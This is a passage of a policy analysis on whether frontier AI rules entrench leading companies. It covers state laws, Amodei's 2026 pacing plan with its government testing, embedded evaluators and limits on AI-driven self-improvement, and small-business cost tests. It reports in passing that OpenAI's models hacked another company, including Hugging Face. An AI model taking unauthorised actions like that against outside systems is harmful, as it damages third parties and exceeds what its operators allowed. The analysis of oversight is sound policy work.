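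One proposed federal remedy would help small firms less than its supporters imply. The Great American AI Act, a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026, would override for three years state laws aimed at the development of AI models. It would leave in place state laws on the use of AI, WLF explains. Large developers would be free of the state frontier laws during that time, while the ten-person company with the hiring software would still have to follow the rules in every state where it has customers.

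### The missing Commerce Department evaluation

An executive order of December 2025 told the Commerce Department to publish an evaluation of state AI laws that identified "onerous" ones, as LawAI describes. The order also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with such laws. The evaluation was due on 11 March 2026. AI Law Wiki's *News Commerce Dept State AI Laws Assessment 2026* claims that it came out that day and named California's SB 53 among others.

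That claim is almost certainly false. More than a month after the deadline, *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (Axios) listed the evaluation among the steps that agencies had not completed or publicly announced, and WLF wrote on 22 June that the department had not yet published it.

Official documents since then concern only the broadband money. Five days before the March deadline, the department's telecommunications agency had postponed its guidance on which states might be ineligible, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026). Roll Call's *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants* (2026) reports that the agency's notice of 3 September still left other uses of the money to "subsequent guidance". States were waiting for that guidance on 30 September, according to *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (Keith,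 2026). The notice doesn't show whether the department finished its evaluation after June, but there is no good evidence that the department ever put SB 53 or any other frontier law on an official list.

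## Would frontier AI rules entrench the leading companies?

Small firms complain mostly about laws on hiring tools and chatbots. Critics of frontier AI rules worry instead that these rules protect the leading AI companies by raising their rivals' costs more than their own, an effect known as entrenchment. The state laws on frontier AI probably have little of this effect. A federal rule that let officials delay or refuse a new model could have much more, and Anthropic is now asking Congress for one.

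### Who makes the charge

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, has made repeated accusations against Anthropic. In October 2025 he wrote that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Sacks also held Anthropic mainly responsible for the state laws that he thinks are damaging startups.

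In August 2026 David Sacks added an argument about delay. He said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue driving licences, and that it would "create long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval" (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*). When Amodei published a fuller plan in November, Sacks returned to the issue of cost. "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb," he wrote, especially if they sell a single family of models. He thought the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses now use (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

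The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) advocates for startups, which it calls Little Tech. Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) called bad government policy the biggest threat to startups in *The Little Tech Agenda*. The firm argues in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* that a large company can assign dozens of lawyers and engineers to a complicated law, while a startup already has trouble paying for chips and researchers. Appenzeller and Perault (2025) predict in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds* that compliance costs on model development will produce "a more concentrated AI market".

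California, New York and Illinois have since adopted revenue thresholds, so a16z got much of what it asked for in that title. But the firm also objects, in *What Counts as an AI Startup*, that some fast-growing startups could end up with the same compliance burdens as the largest technology companies. This has some support from Trebbi and colleagues' finding that mid-sized firms spend the largest share of their wages on compliance.

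Adam Thierer, of the free-market think tank R Street Institute, is more concerned with who writes the rules. He has observed that the leading AI companies often write AI regulation themselves, according to an essay on the R Street site. The essay adds that legislators turn to these companies because legislators lack the expertise. R Street's *The high price of regulating AI* summarises Thierer's position as letting people experiment with a technology unless it poses a concrete, near-term threat, and using targeted laws against specific abuses.

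These critics often conflate the claim that the leading companies may want rules in order to exclude rivals with the claim that the rules may exclude rivals even if all their supporters are sincere. Sacks acknowledged in March 2026 that Anthropic might be acting from ideology rather than a wish to exclude competitors, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026). The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* sets Amodei's motives aside and argues that his proposals would protect incumbents anyway. Lobbying records can provide evidence of motive, but they can't settle the effect, which depends on what a rule costs and how long it delays a product.

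### The economics behind the charge

The claim about motive goes back to George Stigler, the economist who also proposed the narrow definition of a barrier to entry. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), he argued that industries generally obtain regulation for their own benefit, and that any industry with enough political power will use that power to control entry. He pointed out that the federal airline regulator had not allowed any new major carriers since it was created in 1938.

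Stigler also tested the idea on state weight limits for trucks in the early 1930s. Railways wanted low limits because trucks were taking their freight. He found that states tended to allow heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them, and where rail journeys were too long for trucks to compete well. The limits seemed to follow the strength of the interested parties. Frontier AI has the features that make capture likely in this theory, since a handful of companies each have billions of dollars at stake and their customers are scattered.

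The claim about effect owes more to Steven Salop and David Scheffman's *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). They showed that a company can profit from a cost that it has to pay itself, provided that the cost weakens its rivals enough to push up the market price. If the company has *q* customers, pays *K* a year to comply and can raise its yearly price by Δ*p* without losing customers, it comes out ahead when

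*q* × Δ*p* > *K*

A company with 50 million subscribers that spends $5 million a year on compliance can recover the money by raising its price ten cents a year per subscriber. Because such a small increase is enough, the charge that the rules entrench leading companies deserves to be taken seriously. But the price goes up only if the rule removes or weakens a competitor. In the free-entry model, a $5 million cost hardly ever does that when entry costs $1 billion, so the leading company almost always loses the $5 million.

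A rule can also raise rivals' costs by using up something they have less of. In 1968, Oliver Williamson analysed an American case in which a small coal company had accused the miners' union and the large coal companies of agreeing on wages that small mines couldn't afford. The large mines used more machinery and fewer miners per ton of coal, so a higher wage hurt them less. In frontier AI, a duty that takes up researchers' time would hurt a 40-person lab with $2 billion in the bank much more than the dollar cost suggests.

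### What the leading companies lobbied for

The best evidence for the claim about motive is Sam Altman's testimony to a Senate subcommittee in May 2023. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked for a new agency to license the most capable models. OpenAI was then the clear leader, and licensing is the kind of rule most likely to keep competitors out. But Altman also said that the rules should not burden smaller startups.

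When California legislators wrote SB 1047 the next year, the largest companies opposed it. OpenAI argued in a letter that such rules should come from the federal government, and Google and Meta also objected. The venture capital firm a16z and the startup incubator Y Combinator opposed the bill too, so the companies expected to benefit from it were on the same side as backers of the startups it was expected to hurt. Elon Musk supported it, although his company xAI was a newcomer. Anthropic asked for amendments and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

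Amodei gave his account of this in a long post on X, which appeared in Chinese on 7 December in 凤凰网's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”* (2026). He recalls that all the large companies hated SB 1047 far more than they normally dislike legislation, and that a veto was almost certain unless at least one of them became neutral. He says he spent weeks drafting alternatives and trying to soften the opposition, and that one investor made a mafia-style threat to get Anthropic to oppose the bill outright. Amodei is defending his company's record, but the other companies' public positions at the time fit his description of them.

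The New York record is similar. Technology trade groups opposed the RAISE Act, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark complained in June 2025 that its fines could endanger smaller companies. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the law only after Governor Hochul negotiated changes that brought it closer to California's. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include a16z and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has campaigned against the bill's author, Alex Bores. Amodei says Anthropic has paid for efforts to counter the fund.

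Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) reports that OpenAI also opposed California's SB 53, while Anthropic endorsed it after calling a proposed federal ban on state AI laws "too blunt". Amodei says the bill's author had to weaken it until at least one large company besides Anthropic would stay neutral. If the leading companies had expected tough rules to shut out their rivals, they would have had little reason to ask for weaker ones.

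A subtler kind of capture would fit this record better. The leading companies might resist a rule until it requires only what they already do, then accept it, knowing that newcomers will have to do the same work from scratch. SB 53 looks a little like this, because several of the covered companies had published safety frameworks before any law required one. But a newcomer doesn't need a framework under SB 53 until its revenue passes $500 million, so the law gives the leaders very little protection.

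Thierer's point about authorship clearly applies to Anthropic, the hardest company to clear of the charge. Anthropic's transparency proposal supplied a revenue figure for SB 53. Amodei says an earlier, stricter Anthropic draft also contributed to the bill, and that the company played a key part in passing the Illinois law. In 2026 Anthropic turned its framework into draft federal legislation.

Kahn reports Amodei's claim that Anthropic tries to slow down frontier developers while giving smaller competitors an advantage. Many of the proposals Anthropic has backed do exempt companies with low revenue or low training costs. This counts in its favour, since a company trying to keep out startups would be unlikely to draft them that way. But Anthropic might still want to hold back a well-funded challenger or a developer of open-weight models. Amodei says he wants rules that leave room for open-weight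 models while dealing with their particular risks.

By the end of 2026, other leaders had moved in the same direction. On 30 November, Altman and Brockman called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. In August, after its own models hacked another company, OpenAI had asked California to strengthen SB 53, so alarm explains the shift at least as well as a plan to exclude rivals does. But OpenAI and Anthropic have also grown much larger since 2024, and each now has more to protect. Sincere campaigners and people who stand to profit often support the same law, an alliance that the economist Bruce Yandle named "bootleggers and Baptists" in 1983 because both groups wanted a ban on Sunday alcohol sales.

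### Which designs do most to keep newcomers out?

The state laws' defenders have a good reply to the critics, which is that compute and revenue thresholds exempt nearly every newcomer and the full duties cost a small fraction of what a frontier training run does. Kahn defends regulation more generally by noting that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants, even though large chains probably find it easier than family restaurants to comply with health and labour rules. This comparison doesn't help much with frontier AI, where seven or eight companies owe the full duties in California. Losing one frontier developer could matter a lot, whereas San Francisco could lose 50 restaurants without most diners noticing.

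The effect of a stricter rule depends more on how long it delays a release than on how much paperwork it requires. Suppose that Developer A, the invented lab with no sales, spends $600 million a year. If a rule keeps its finished model off the market for two months, A spends another $100 million before it can earn anything. The true loss is smaller if its staff can start on the next model in the meantime. Developer D, with $20 billion in revenue, also has to wait, but it can keep selling its previous model.

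The table ranks five designs by their likely effect on entry, starting with the least harmful.

| Rule | What it does to a newcomer | Likely effect on entry |
|---|---|---|
| A wait before a frontier-advancing model may help build the next | Nothing, until the newcomer takes the lead | Could help newcomers |
| Disclosure | Takes some staff time but delays nothing | Very small |
| Annual external audit | Adds a fee and takes more staff time | Small, unless auditors are scarce |
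| Testing before release | Holds up what may be its only product | Moderate, or large if there is a queue |
| Licensing | Puts its whole investment at risk of a refusal | Largest |

Disclosure could even help newcomers, which can read the leaders' frameworks before writing their own. Frazier (2026), in *The AI Frontier Must be Fiercely Competitive*, worries a great deal about regulation that protects incumbents, but he lists SB 53's disclosures among the information that helps customers judge risk. He expects corporate buyers choosing between equally capable models to consider which is safer. A careful small lab could win business by being safer, though a bank may still trust the company with the longest record.

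An annual audit doesn't delay a release, so its effect depends on the supply of auditors. If only three firms in the country can audit a frontier model, the largest developers will probably book them first. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, likes the FRONTIER Act partly because it would create an open market for outside verifiers, drawing on former AI company engineers and people from the insurance industry. More verifiers would lower fees and shorten waits, but new labs would want to hire some of the same engineers.

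Frazier compares AI regulation with drug approval, in which long trials and government review protect the large pharmaceutical companies. He goes too far in calling upstart drug developers an oxymoron, since small biotech companies discover many new drugs. But they often sell or license a drug to a large company before the most expensive trials. Mandatory testing of AI models could have a similar result. New labs might still invent things but sell themselves to a leading company before reaching the market. A firm deadline for the testing agency would limit the damage. If the agency had to decide within 30 days, the wait would cost Developer A at most about $50 million.

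Licensing adds the risk of losing everything. If a newcomer must spend *F* before it learns whether it will get a licence, and the chance of refusal is *r*, it has to expect earnings of at least

*F* / (1 − *r*)

in the cases where it succeeds. With *F* at $1 billion and a one-in-five chance of refusal, that comes to $1.25 billion. The extra $250 million is 50 times the $5 million assumed for a year of full duties under the state laws. A licence granted before training starts would put less money at risk, but officials would then have to judge a model that doesn't exist yet. An established company can also show them its earlier models, while a newcomer has nothing to show.

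### Amodei's November 2026 plan

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and "pacing the frontier". The plan goes well beyond the disclosure laws that Anthropic supported in 2025. In June, he had written that the government should block or reverse the release of unsafe models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

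According to *AI*, a two-part newsletter post about the plan (Parekh, 2026), the rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. That limit answers most of Sacks's complaint about small custom models, because a company that adapts a model for an insurer's claims department is not near the frontier. Sacks is right that per-model duties cost more for a business with dozens of models, but the business would owe none unless it was at or near the frontier. The rules pose the greatest risk to well-funded challengers that have almost caught up. If Congress used the size test from Anthropic's June framework, Developer A would stay exempt until it spent more than $1 billion in a year on AI research.

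Risk assessments are the least burdensome part of the plan. Deutscher (2026), in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*, explains that a company would have to do one whenever it starts developing a model or begins using one internally. A lab close enough to the frontier would therefore have to do them even if it never released anything. Writing an assessment takes staff time but needn't delay the work.

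Testing and auditing would be a much heavier burden. A federal agency or a government-licensed auditor would test each frontier model and simulate cyberattacks to see whether anyone could steal the weights. The government could then block a release or even an internal training run. It could also stop a model that crossed a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety and security. Parekh describes the combination as close to "a license to train", which puts it at the bottom of the table above, among the rules that most discourage entry.

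How hard this would be on a newcomer depends on what counts as a matching improvement. Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional engineers to safety work, which is over twice Developer A's staff. If regulators expected a similar effort from everyone, A could not afford to comply. A small lab with few employees and one data centre might do quite well under a performance standard, such as a requirement that testers be unable to steal its model weights.

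In September, Amodei had also suggested limiting the computing power that companies use for capabilities research. That would have burdened newcomers less, because only companies with enormous numbers of chips would have reached the limit. He now prefers capability thresholds, arguing that they reward companies for making models safer. This is a respectable reason, but he dropped the version that would most clearly have handicapped the largest companies.

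Amodei wants agencies to follow a defined administrative process when deciding whether to block a model. He argues in his post on X that agencies are often lenient when they have unlimited discretion and stricter in practice when they must justify their decisions, for instance to a court. The main benefit for competition is that newcomers could read the criteria in advance and appeal a refusal, which they need more than an established company with a Washington office does.

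Embedded evaluators, modeled on bank supervisors, would work inside each company with access like an employee's. If the government placed four in every company, Developer A would have one for every ten of its staff. In a lab that small, a researcher would often have to brief them and answer their questions.

Banking gives some idea of how newcomers fare in closely supervised industries. Robert Adams and Jacob Gramlich, in *Where Are All the New Banks?* (2014), noted that Americans founded more than 2,000 banks between 1990 and 2008 but only seven between 2009 and 2013, after the financial crisis led to tighter regulation. Low interest rates and a weak economy had also made banking much less profitable. Adams and Gramlich estimated that at least 75% of the fall would have happened without any change in regulation, so the effect of regulation could still be substantial, but it is much smaller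 than the full drop in new banks.

### Would a wait of 60 to 90 days hold back leaders or followers?

Under the speed limit, the newest part of the plan, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to help build the next one. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI speeds up the development of its successor.

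The cost of waiting depends on how much the new model helps. If it lets researchers work *s* times as fast as the old one, a wait of *w* days sets the company back by

*w* × (1 − 1/*s*)

If the new model makes research one and a half times as fast, the company loses 30 days of progress from a 90-day wait and 20 days from a 60-day wait. Anthropic has imposed a 14-day wait on itself, and on the same assumption it loses less than five days. Its staff can still use the new model for safety and security work during that wait.

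Anthropic's own wait applies only after it trains a model that advances the frontier. If Congress used the same trigger, the rule would clearly favour challengers, because the leader would have to wait while a follower that was catching up would not. Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and a follower three months behind could draw level in three to five generations, all else being equal. Once the follower produced the best model, it would have to wait too.

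Congress might instead compare each new model with the same company's previous one. All the frontier companies would then have to wait, and the gaps between them would stay about the same. A challenger that trained new models more often than the leader would have to wait more often, so this version could protect the leader. The choice between these two triggers matters more for competition than the choice between a 60-day wait and a 90-day wait.

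Followers would probably gain less than the arithmetic implies, because they learn from the companies ahead of them. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American developers would also slow Chinese ones, who benefit from the abilities of American models. The wait would also slow an American startup that uses a leader's model to write its code, if the leader holds back its new model until the wait is over.

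BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the gap between Anthropic's 14 days and the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends for everyone to commercial pressure. A company that waits alone falls behind, so a sincere company has a strong reason to want a law that also binds its rivals. Outsiders would find it hard to distinguish that motive from regulatory capture.

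Two other parts of Amodei's plan fit badly with a capture strategy. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz 2026) quotes passages in which he says that federal law should mainly be a floor, so that states can go further, and that complying with it should not protect a company from lawsuits. An incumbent writing rules to suit itself would be more likely to ask for a single national standard and protection from liability. However, the draft bill that leaked in October would have overridden state laws more broadly. Amodei now calls that a mistake and says he had not read the text.

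### How concentrated is the market already?

The harm from losing a competitor depends on how many others remain. In the Cournot model, the gap between price and cost is proportional to 1/(*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of firms. Going from eight firms to seven widens the gap by 12.5%, while going from three to two widens it by a third.

Some parts of the AI market are closer to the second case. Frazier wrote in January 2026 that OpenAI had about 60% of the market for consumer AI services. Competition authorities measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding the results, and the US agencies regard a market with a total above 1,800 as highly concentrated. OpenAI's share alone contributes about 3,600. But market share doesn't reflect the fact that several of OpenAI's rivals can train models about as good.

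The leaders can also change quickly. Amodei recalls that when he was negotiating over SB 1047, Anthropic had about 500 employees and did not count as a large AI company. Kahn reports that by August 2026 Anthropic's annualized revenue was $65 billion, more than seven times the figure at the end of 2025. OpenAI's early lead did not keep Anthropic out. Most of Anthropic's revenue growth came after California's law took effect in January, but by then it was already an established company with billions of dollars in investment.

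People on both sides of the regulatory argument think AI tends towards concentration. Frazier expects this as long as progress depends on more data, chips, energy and expensive talent. Business customers also complain about the cost of switching models, according to the essay on the R Street site. Amodei agrees that the need for computing power concentrates economic power, but thinks this is very different from ending up with only one or a few companies.

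The small gaps between developers are the best evidence against monopoly. Amodei says the American leaders are a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China, whose companies publish many of the best open-weight models. As long as that holds, leaders can charge a lot for their newest abilities but not for those that were new a year ago, because customers can download something similar.

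Recursive self-improvement could change this. If a slightly better model lets its owner improve the next one faster, a lead of three months could grow to six and then twelve, and followers might never catch up. Limiting how fast the leader can advance would then do more for competition than any exemption for startups. If the gains from self-improvement soon shrink, or spread quickly to other companies, one company is less likely to dominate the market and the limit matters less.

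### What has happened since SB 53 took effect?

California's law has been in force since January 2026, and no company seems to have publicly blamed it for closing down, leaving the state or postponing a model. The delays that year had other causes. The Commerce Department's order took two Anthropic models off the market in June. OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks after its models hacked Hugging Face. Anthropic has put off pretraining its next model from November to at least January, and has paused general releases of new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse.

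Investors have continued to fund new labs, which suggests that the prospect of regulation has not scared them away. Humans&, a California company founded by former staff of Anthropic, xAI and Google, raised $480 million in January, within weeks of the law taking effect. In March, AMI Labs, founded by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, raised about $1 billion in Paris, where the compute threshold for the full duties is a tenth of California's. These investments don't show how the full duties affect a challenger, because neither lab is close to $500 million in revenue.

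The law is also a weak test of stricter rules because it requires no audit or approval. The New York and Illinois laws have not yet taken effect. Investors had expected such rules since at least 2024, so part of any effect may have come before the law. The AI boom could easily hide the rest, and nobody can observe the labs that founders decided not to start.

Even without these problems, a year would be far too short. Suppose ten well-funded labs would normally start each year, the number varies only by chance, and the law deters one a year. That difference is so small compared with the normal variation that an analyst would need about 76 years of data from before the law and another 76 from after it to be reasonably confident of the effect. If the law deterred five a year, the analyst would still need almost two and a half years of data on each side.

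## How would an analyst measure the effect on entry?

A modest effect on entry could take decades to show up in market data, so an agency writing a frontier AI rule would have to estimate the effect in advance. The RFA gives the agency a starting point but no formula. An agency can't certify a rule that would have a "significant" effect on a "substantial" number of small entities, but Congress never defined those terms. Agencies often use a cost-to-revenue test, which divides a firm's yearly compliance cost by its yearly revenue and compares the result with a set percentage.

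### Where the usual percentages come from

The best-known percentages are 1% and 3%. In guidance for its rule-writers, EPA (2006) explains that it has often used 1% of a firm's sales as the level below which a cost is not significant, and 3% as the level above which it clearly is. EPA then considers how many small entities face such costs:

| Cost as a share of sales | Small entities facing that cost | EPA's presumption |
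|---|---|---|
| Under 1% for all of them | Any number | The agency may certify |
| 1% or more | Fewer than 1,000, and under 20% of those regulated | The agency may certify |
| 1% or more | 20% or more of those regulated, or at least 1,000 | None |
| 3% or more | Fewer than 100, and under 20% of those regulated | The agency may certify |
| 3% or more | Fewer than 100, but 20% or more of those regulated | None |
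| 3% or more | 100 to 999, and under 20% of those regulated | None |
| 3% or more | 100 to 999 and 20% or more of those regulated, or at least 1,000 | The agency should not certify |

EPA offers these numbers only as examples and expects its staff to choose thresholds that suit each rule. It thinks profits would be a more accurate measure, but it prefers sales because data on small firms' profits are scarce.

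The SBA Office of Advocacy uses a lower threshold in the May 2012 edition of its guide for agencies. It suggests that a cost could be significant if it exceeds 1% of revenue, 5% of labour costs or 10% of profits. It would treat a quarter of the affected small firms as a substantial number, even if that means five firms out of 20. It also cites examples of significant effects from the 1980 debates in Congress, including 175 hours of record-keeping a year and a strong disincentive to seek capital. BIS's 2024 reporting proposal implied about 333 hours a year for each company, so its effect could have been significant by the record-keeping example, even though the cost was only about $52,000.

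The Office of Advocacy and EPA also disagree about whether to compare small firms with large ones. The Office of Advocacy thinks a rule can be significant solely because it makes it harder for small firms to compete with larger rivals. EPA reads the Act to mean that significance depends on the absolute size of the cost, and uses comparisons with large firms only as extra information. The Office of Advocacy's reading better suits anyone worried about entrenchment, because entrenchment depends on relative costs.

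Agencies often don't say which test they used. The Government Accountability Office examined 37 certifications by three agencies and found that 13 included no threshold for "significant" and 27 included none for "substantial". Without fixed definitions, the Office of Advocacy has trouble judging objectively whether an agency has complied, according to the Congressional Research Service's *SBA Office of Advocacy*.

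Mulligan (2026), the current chief counsel for advocacy, criticizes percentage tests in *Unlawful Disregard for Small Business Regulatory Burdens*. He points out that 50 rules could each cost a firm 2% of its revenue, and together take all of it, without any rule reaching a 3% threshold. The Department of Health and Human Services uses a threshold of 3% to 5%. Mulligan also objects to averages, because a rule can cost small firms 2% of their combined revenue while costing some of them more than 20% of their own.

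Mulligan examined only rules from the Biden administration, so the study doesn't show whether other administrations did any better. The objections to percentages apply under any president. But any threshold leaves some costs without a full analysis, and an agency with no threshold would have to write a full analysis of even trivial rules.

### An invented rule

Suppose a federal agency proposes a rule for every developer that has trained a model using more than 10^25 operations, regardless of revenue. Each developer would have to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and pay for an annual audit. Assume compliance costs each developer $2 million a year: $1 million for the audit, $800,000 for the framework and the testing that supports it, and $200,000 for incident reporting.

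Assume also that the rule covers 30 developers. Six are small entities, namely Developer A, Developer C and four companies like Developer B. Another 15 have revenue of about $300 million each, and the remaining nine, including Developer D, have more than $500 million. Developer C's university spends $5 billion a year, of which its AI lab spends $20 million.

| Developer | What the analyst divides $2 million by | Result |
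|---|---|---|
| A, a lab with no sales | Revenue of zero | Undefined |
| B, a small company | $30 million in revenue | 6.7% |
| C, a university lab | The university's $5 billion budget | 0.04% |
| C, a university lab | The lab's own $20 million budget | 10% |
| D, a leading company | $20 billion in revenue | 0.01% |

B's burden is more than twice EPA's 3% level and over 600 times D's. With a 5% profit margin, B would go from a profit of $1.5 million to a loss of $500,000. A young AI company is more likely to be losing money already, which makes a profit test useless. The Office of Advocacy notes that more than 60% of small businesses do not claim a profit.

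C needs a different denominator because universities don't have sales in the ordinary sense. EPA compares a nonprofit's compliance cost with its yearly operating spending. The agency writing the rule would probably use the whole university's budget and conclude that the cost is trivial. But if the university makes the lab pay, the lab loses a tenth of its budget and might stop training models that large. The analyst should report the cost as a share of both budgets.

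Four of the six small entities, or 67%, face a cost above 3% of revenue. Because there are fewer than 100 of them, EPA's table gives no presumption either way. The Office of Advocacy's guide would support a full analysis, since the costs exceed 1% of revenue for well over a quarter of the affected small entities. A full analysis seems right, because without one the agency would ignore a serious burden on most of the small developers it regulates.

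An agency could reach the opposite conclusion by averaging. The four companies like B have combined revenue of $120 million, A has none, and C's university has a budget of $5 billion. The rule costs the six of them $12 million a year, or 0.23% of their combined revenue and budget. The university's budget is so large that the average hides the burden on B, which is the problem Mulligan describes.

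### How to measure the cost to a lab without revenue

An analyst cannot judge the burden on A from an undefined ratio, but can compare the $2 million cost with A's capital and spending. The cost is 0.1% of the $2 billion A has raised, 0.3% of the $600 million it spends a year and 1.4% of the $140 million it can pay for a training run. None of these percentages suggests a serious financial burden.

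A more useful measure is how much sooner a lab would run out of money. If a developer has *M* in the bank, spends *s* a year and earns *v* a year, a yearly compliance cost of *k* shortens the time that its money lasts by

*M*/(*s* − *v*) − *M*/(*s* − *v* + *k*)

A's money would last 40 months without the rule and about four days less with it. If B has $60 million in the bank and spends $60 million a year, its money would last 24 months without the rule and 22.5 months with it. That six-week difference can matter to a startup trying to reach its next round of investment. This measure works with or without revenue, so the analyst can compare A and B directly.

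An analyst should count delay separately, because each month of delay would cost A 25 times as much as a year of compliance. The invented rule lets a developer release a model before its annual audit, so the delay should be close to zero. If the agency instead required developers to pass the audit before release, the $2 million figure would leave out most of the rule's cost to A.

The analyst also has to convert one-off costs into yearly ones. If a developer pays *K* at the start for a testing system that lasts *n* years, and its money costs it a rate *r*, the yearly equivalent is

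*K* × *r* / (1 − (1 + *r*)^−*n*)

A $3 million system that lasts three years costs about $1.14 million a year at a 7% discount rate. But investors in a risky startup may expect a 25% return, and at that rate the same system costs $1.54 million a year. Using one low rate for every developer would therefore understate the cost to newcomers.

### How the finding changes with the assumptions

Nobody knows whether $2 million is the right figure, so the analyst should test others. The next table covers the same six small entities, on the assumption that they all pay the same amount.

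| Yearly cost per developer | Share of B's revenue | Share of A's training run | EPA's presumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| $52,000 | 0.17% | 0.04% | The agency may certify |
| $500,000 | 1.7% | 0.4% | None |
| $2 million | 6.7% | 1.4% | None |
| $5 million | 16.7% | 3.6% | None |

The presumption changes at $300,000, which is 1% of B's revenue. No higher cost would change it again, because the table includes no presumption that an agency should do the full analysis when a rule affects fewer than 100 small entities. EPA tells its staff to use their judgement in such cases. It has declined to certify a proposal that regulated only a few small businesses but would have cost them far more than 3% of sales.

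The number of developers matters more. If the rule covered 150 companies like B, the agency should not certify at $2 million. There could be that many, since a run of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million and is getting cheaper. Counts also go out of date quickly. In September 2024, BIS wrote in the Federal Register that all or virtually all models in use fell below its threshold of 10^26 operations. Epoch AI later projected about ten models above that level in 2026.

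A broader definition of "small" can make a rule look less harmful to small firms. The SBA's August 2026 proposal would add a net total of about 114,500 businesses to the small category, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Suppose it reclassified the 15 developers with $300 million in revenue as small entities. The rule would cost each of them 0.7% of revenue, which is below EPA's 1% level. Only four of 21 small entities, or 19%, would then face a significant cost, so the agency could certify under EPA's table even though B would still pay 6.7% of its revenue.

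Splitting the rule could have a similar effect. If the agency issued the framework, reporting and audit duties as separate rules, the audit would cost B 3.3% of revenue, the framework 2.7% and the reports 0.7%, so two of the three rules would fall below a 3% threshold. The Act allows an agency to write one analysis for a series of closely related rules, and the agency should do so here.

### What lighter versions would save, and what they would give up

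The table shows estimates of how B would fare under five lighter alternatives that the agency could consider under section 603(c). The estimates assume that a shared template would halve the cost of the framework and that the government would pay 75% of a small entity's audit fee.

| Alternative | Saving for B | B's remaining cost as a share of revenue | Safety coverage lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt developers with revenue below $500 million | $2 million a year | 0% | 20 of the 30 developers owe nothing |
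| Exempt them from everything except incident reports | $1.8 million a year | 0.7% | No framework or audit from those 20 |
| Give small entities two more years to comply | $2 million in each of the two years | 0%, then 6.7% | Two years of models from six developers |
| Provide a template for the framework | $400,000 a year | 5.3% | Risks that the template leaves out |
| Subsidise audits for small entities | $750,000 a year | 4.2% | None, if the auditors stay independent |

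The full revenue exemption would save developers $40 million of the $60 million annual total. Most of the saving would go to the 15 developers with $300 million in revenue, which are not small entities today. The exemption would also cover A, whose run of 10^26 operations makes it more likely than most to develop a dangerous model. C would get no relief if the agency counted the university's whole revenue. Keeping the incident reports would restore some coverage for $200,000 per developer, but regulators would learn of a dangerous model only after something had gone wrong.

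A later deadline helps companies that are growing fast. If B doubled its revenue every year, the rule would cost 1.7% of revenue by the time it applied. But within about 15 months, the computation needed for a capability that takes 10^26 operations today could fall below the rule's threshold, so a small developer might never have to have a model with that capability audited. A six-month extension would give B time to hire somebody and leave a smaller gap in audits.

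The template and the subsidy work best together. They would cut B's cost to $850,000, or 2.8% of revenue, without exempting any developer. The subsidy would cost taxpayers $4.5 million a year for six small entities, and Congress would have to fund it. A lab with $2 billion in the bank has little need for its $750,000 share, so the agency could limit the subsidy to developers that spend less than perhaps $100 million a year. The C lab would qualify if the limit applied to its own budget.

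A developer that fills in a template may not think about dangers the template leaves out, and the regulator learns less about how the developer reasons. The agency could reduce this risk by making the template optional and ending it with an open question about dangers specific to the model.

### Counting firms that do not exist yet

All these calculations start with developers that the rule already covers, so they leave out founders who decide not to start a lab, companies that stop a project at 9 × 10^24 operations to stay below the rule's threshold, and customers who pay more because a competitor never entered the market.

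The free-entry formula roughly estimates how many firms the rules might keep out of the market. Suppose entering as a company like B costs $50 million, and compliance costs $10 million over the first five years. A market that would otherwise support nine such companies would then support about eight. The threshold of 10^25 operations matters a great deal because it applies the rules to companies for which $10 million is a large part of the cost of entry.

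The loss to customers could be as large as the total cost of compliance. If the company that stayed out would have kept prices 0.5% lower in a market with $10 billion in yearly sales, customers would pay an extra $50 million a year, while all 30 developers together would spend $60 million on compliance. The 0.5% is a guess, so an analyst should also show the result with no price effect.

An agency may count potential entrants even though the courts do not require it to analyse effects on firms that a rule does not cover. Under section 603, the agency estimates how many small entities the rule "will apply" to, and that can include firms that will come under it later. But agencies rarely do more than the minimum. The Government Accountability Office found that agencies ignored indirect effects in 30 of the 37 certifications. Mulligan describes an Energy Department certification for a water-heater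 rule that was based partly on the absence of small American manufacturers at the time. The absence of small firms is a poor reason to ignore entry, because it may mean that they have trouble entering the market.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which auctions licences to use radio spectrum, often must consider firms it can't yet identify. In 2025 it adopted rules for a new auction of wireless licences and, as the order's contents show, attached a final regulatory flexibility analysis before anyone knew who would win. In some earlier analyses of newly opened spectrum, the commission said it did not know how many future licensees would be small and assumed that all of them would be. The FCC's *Updating Competitive Bidding Rules* also cites the challenges new entrants face as a reason to change the auction rules.

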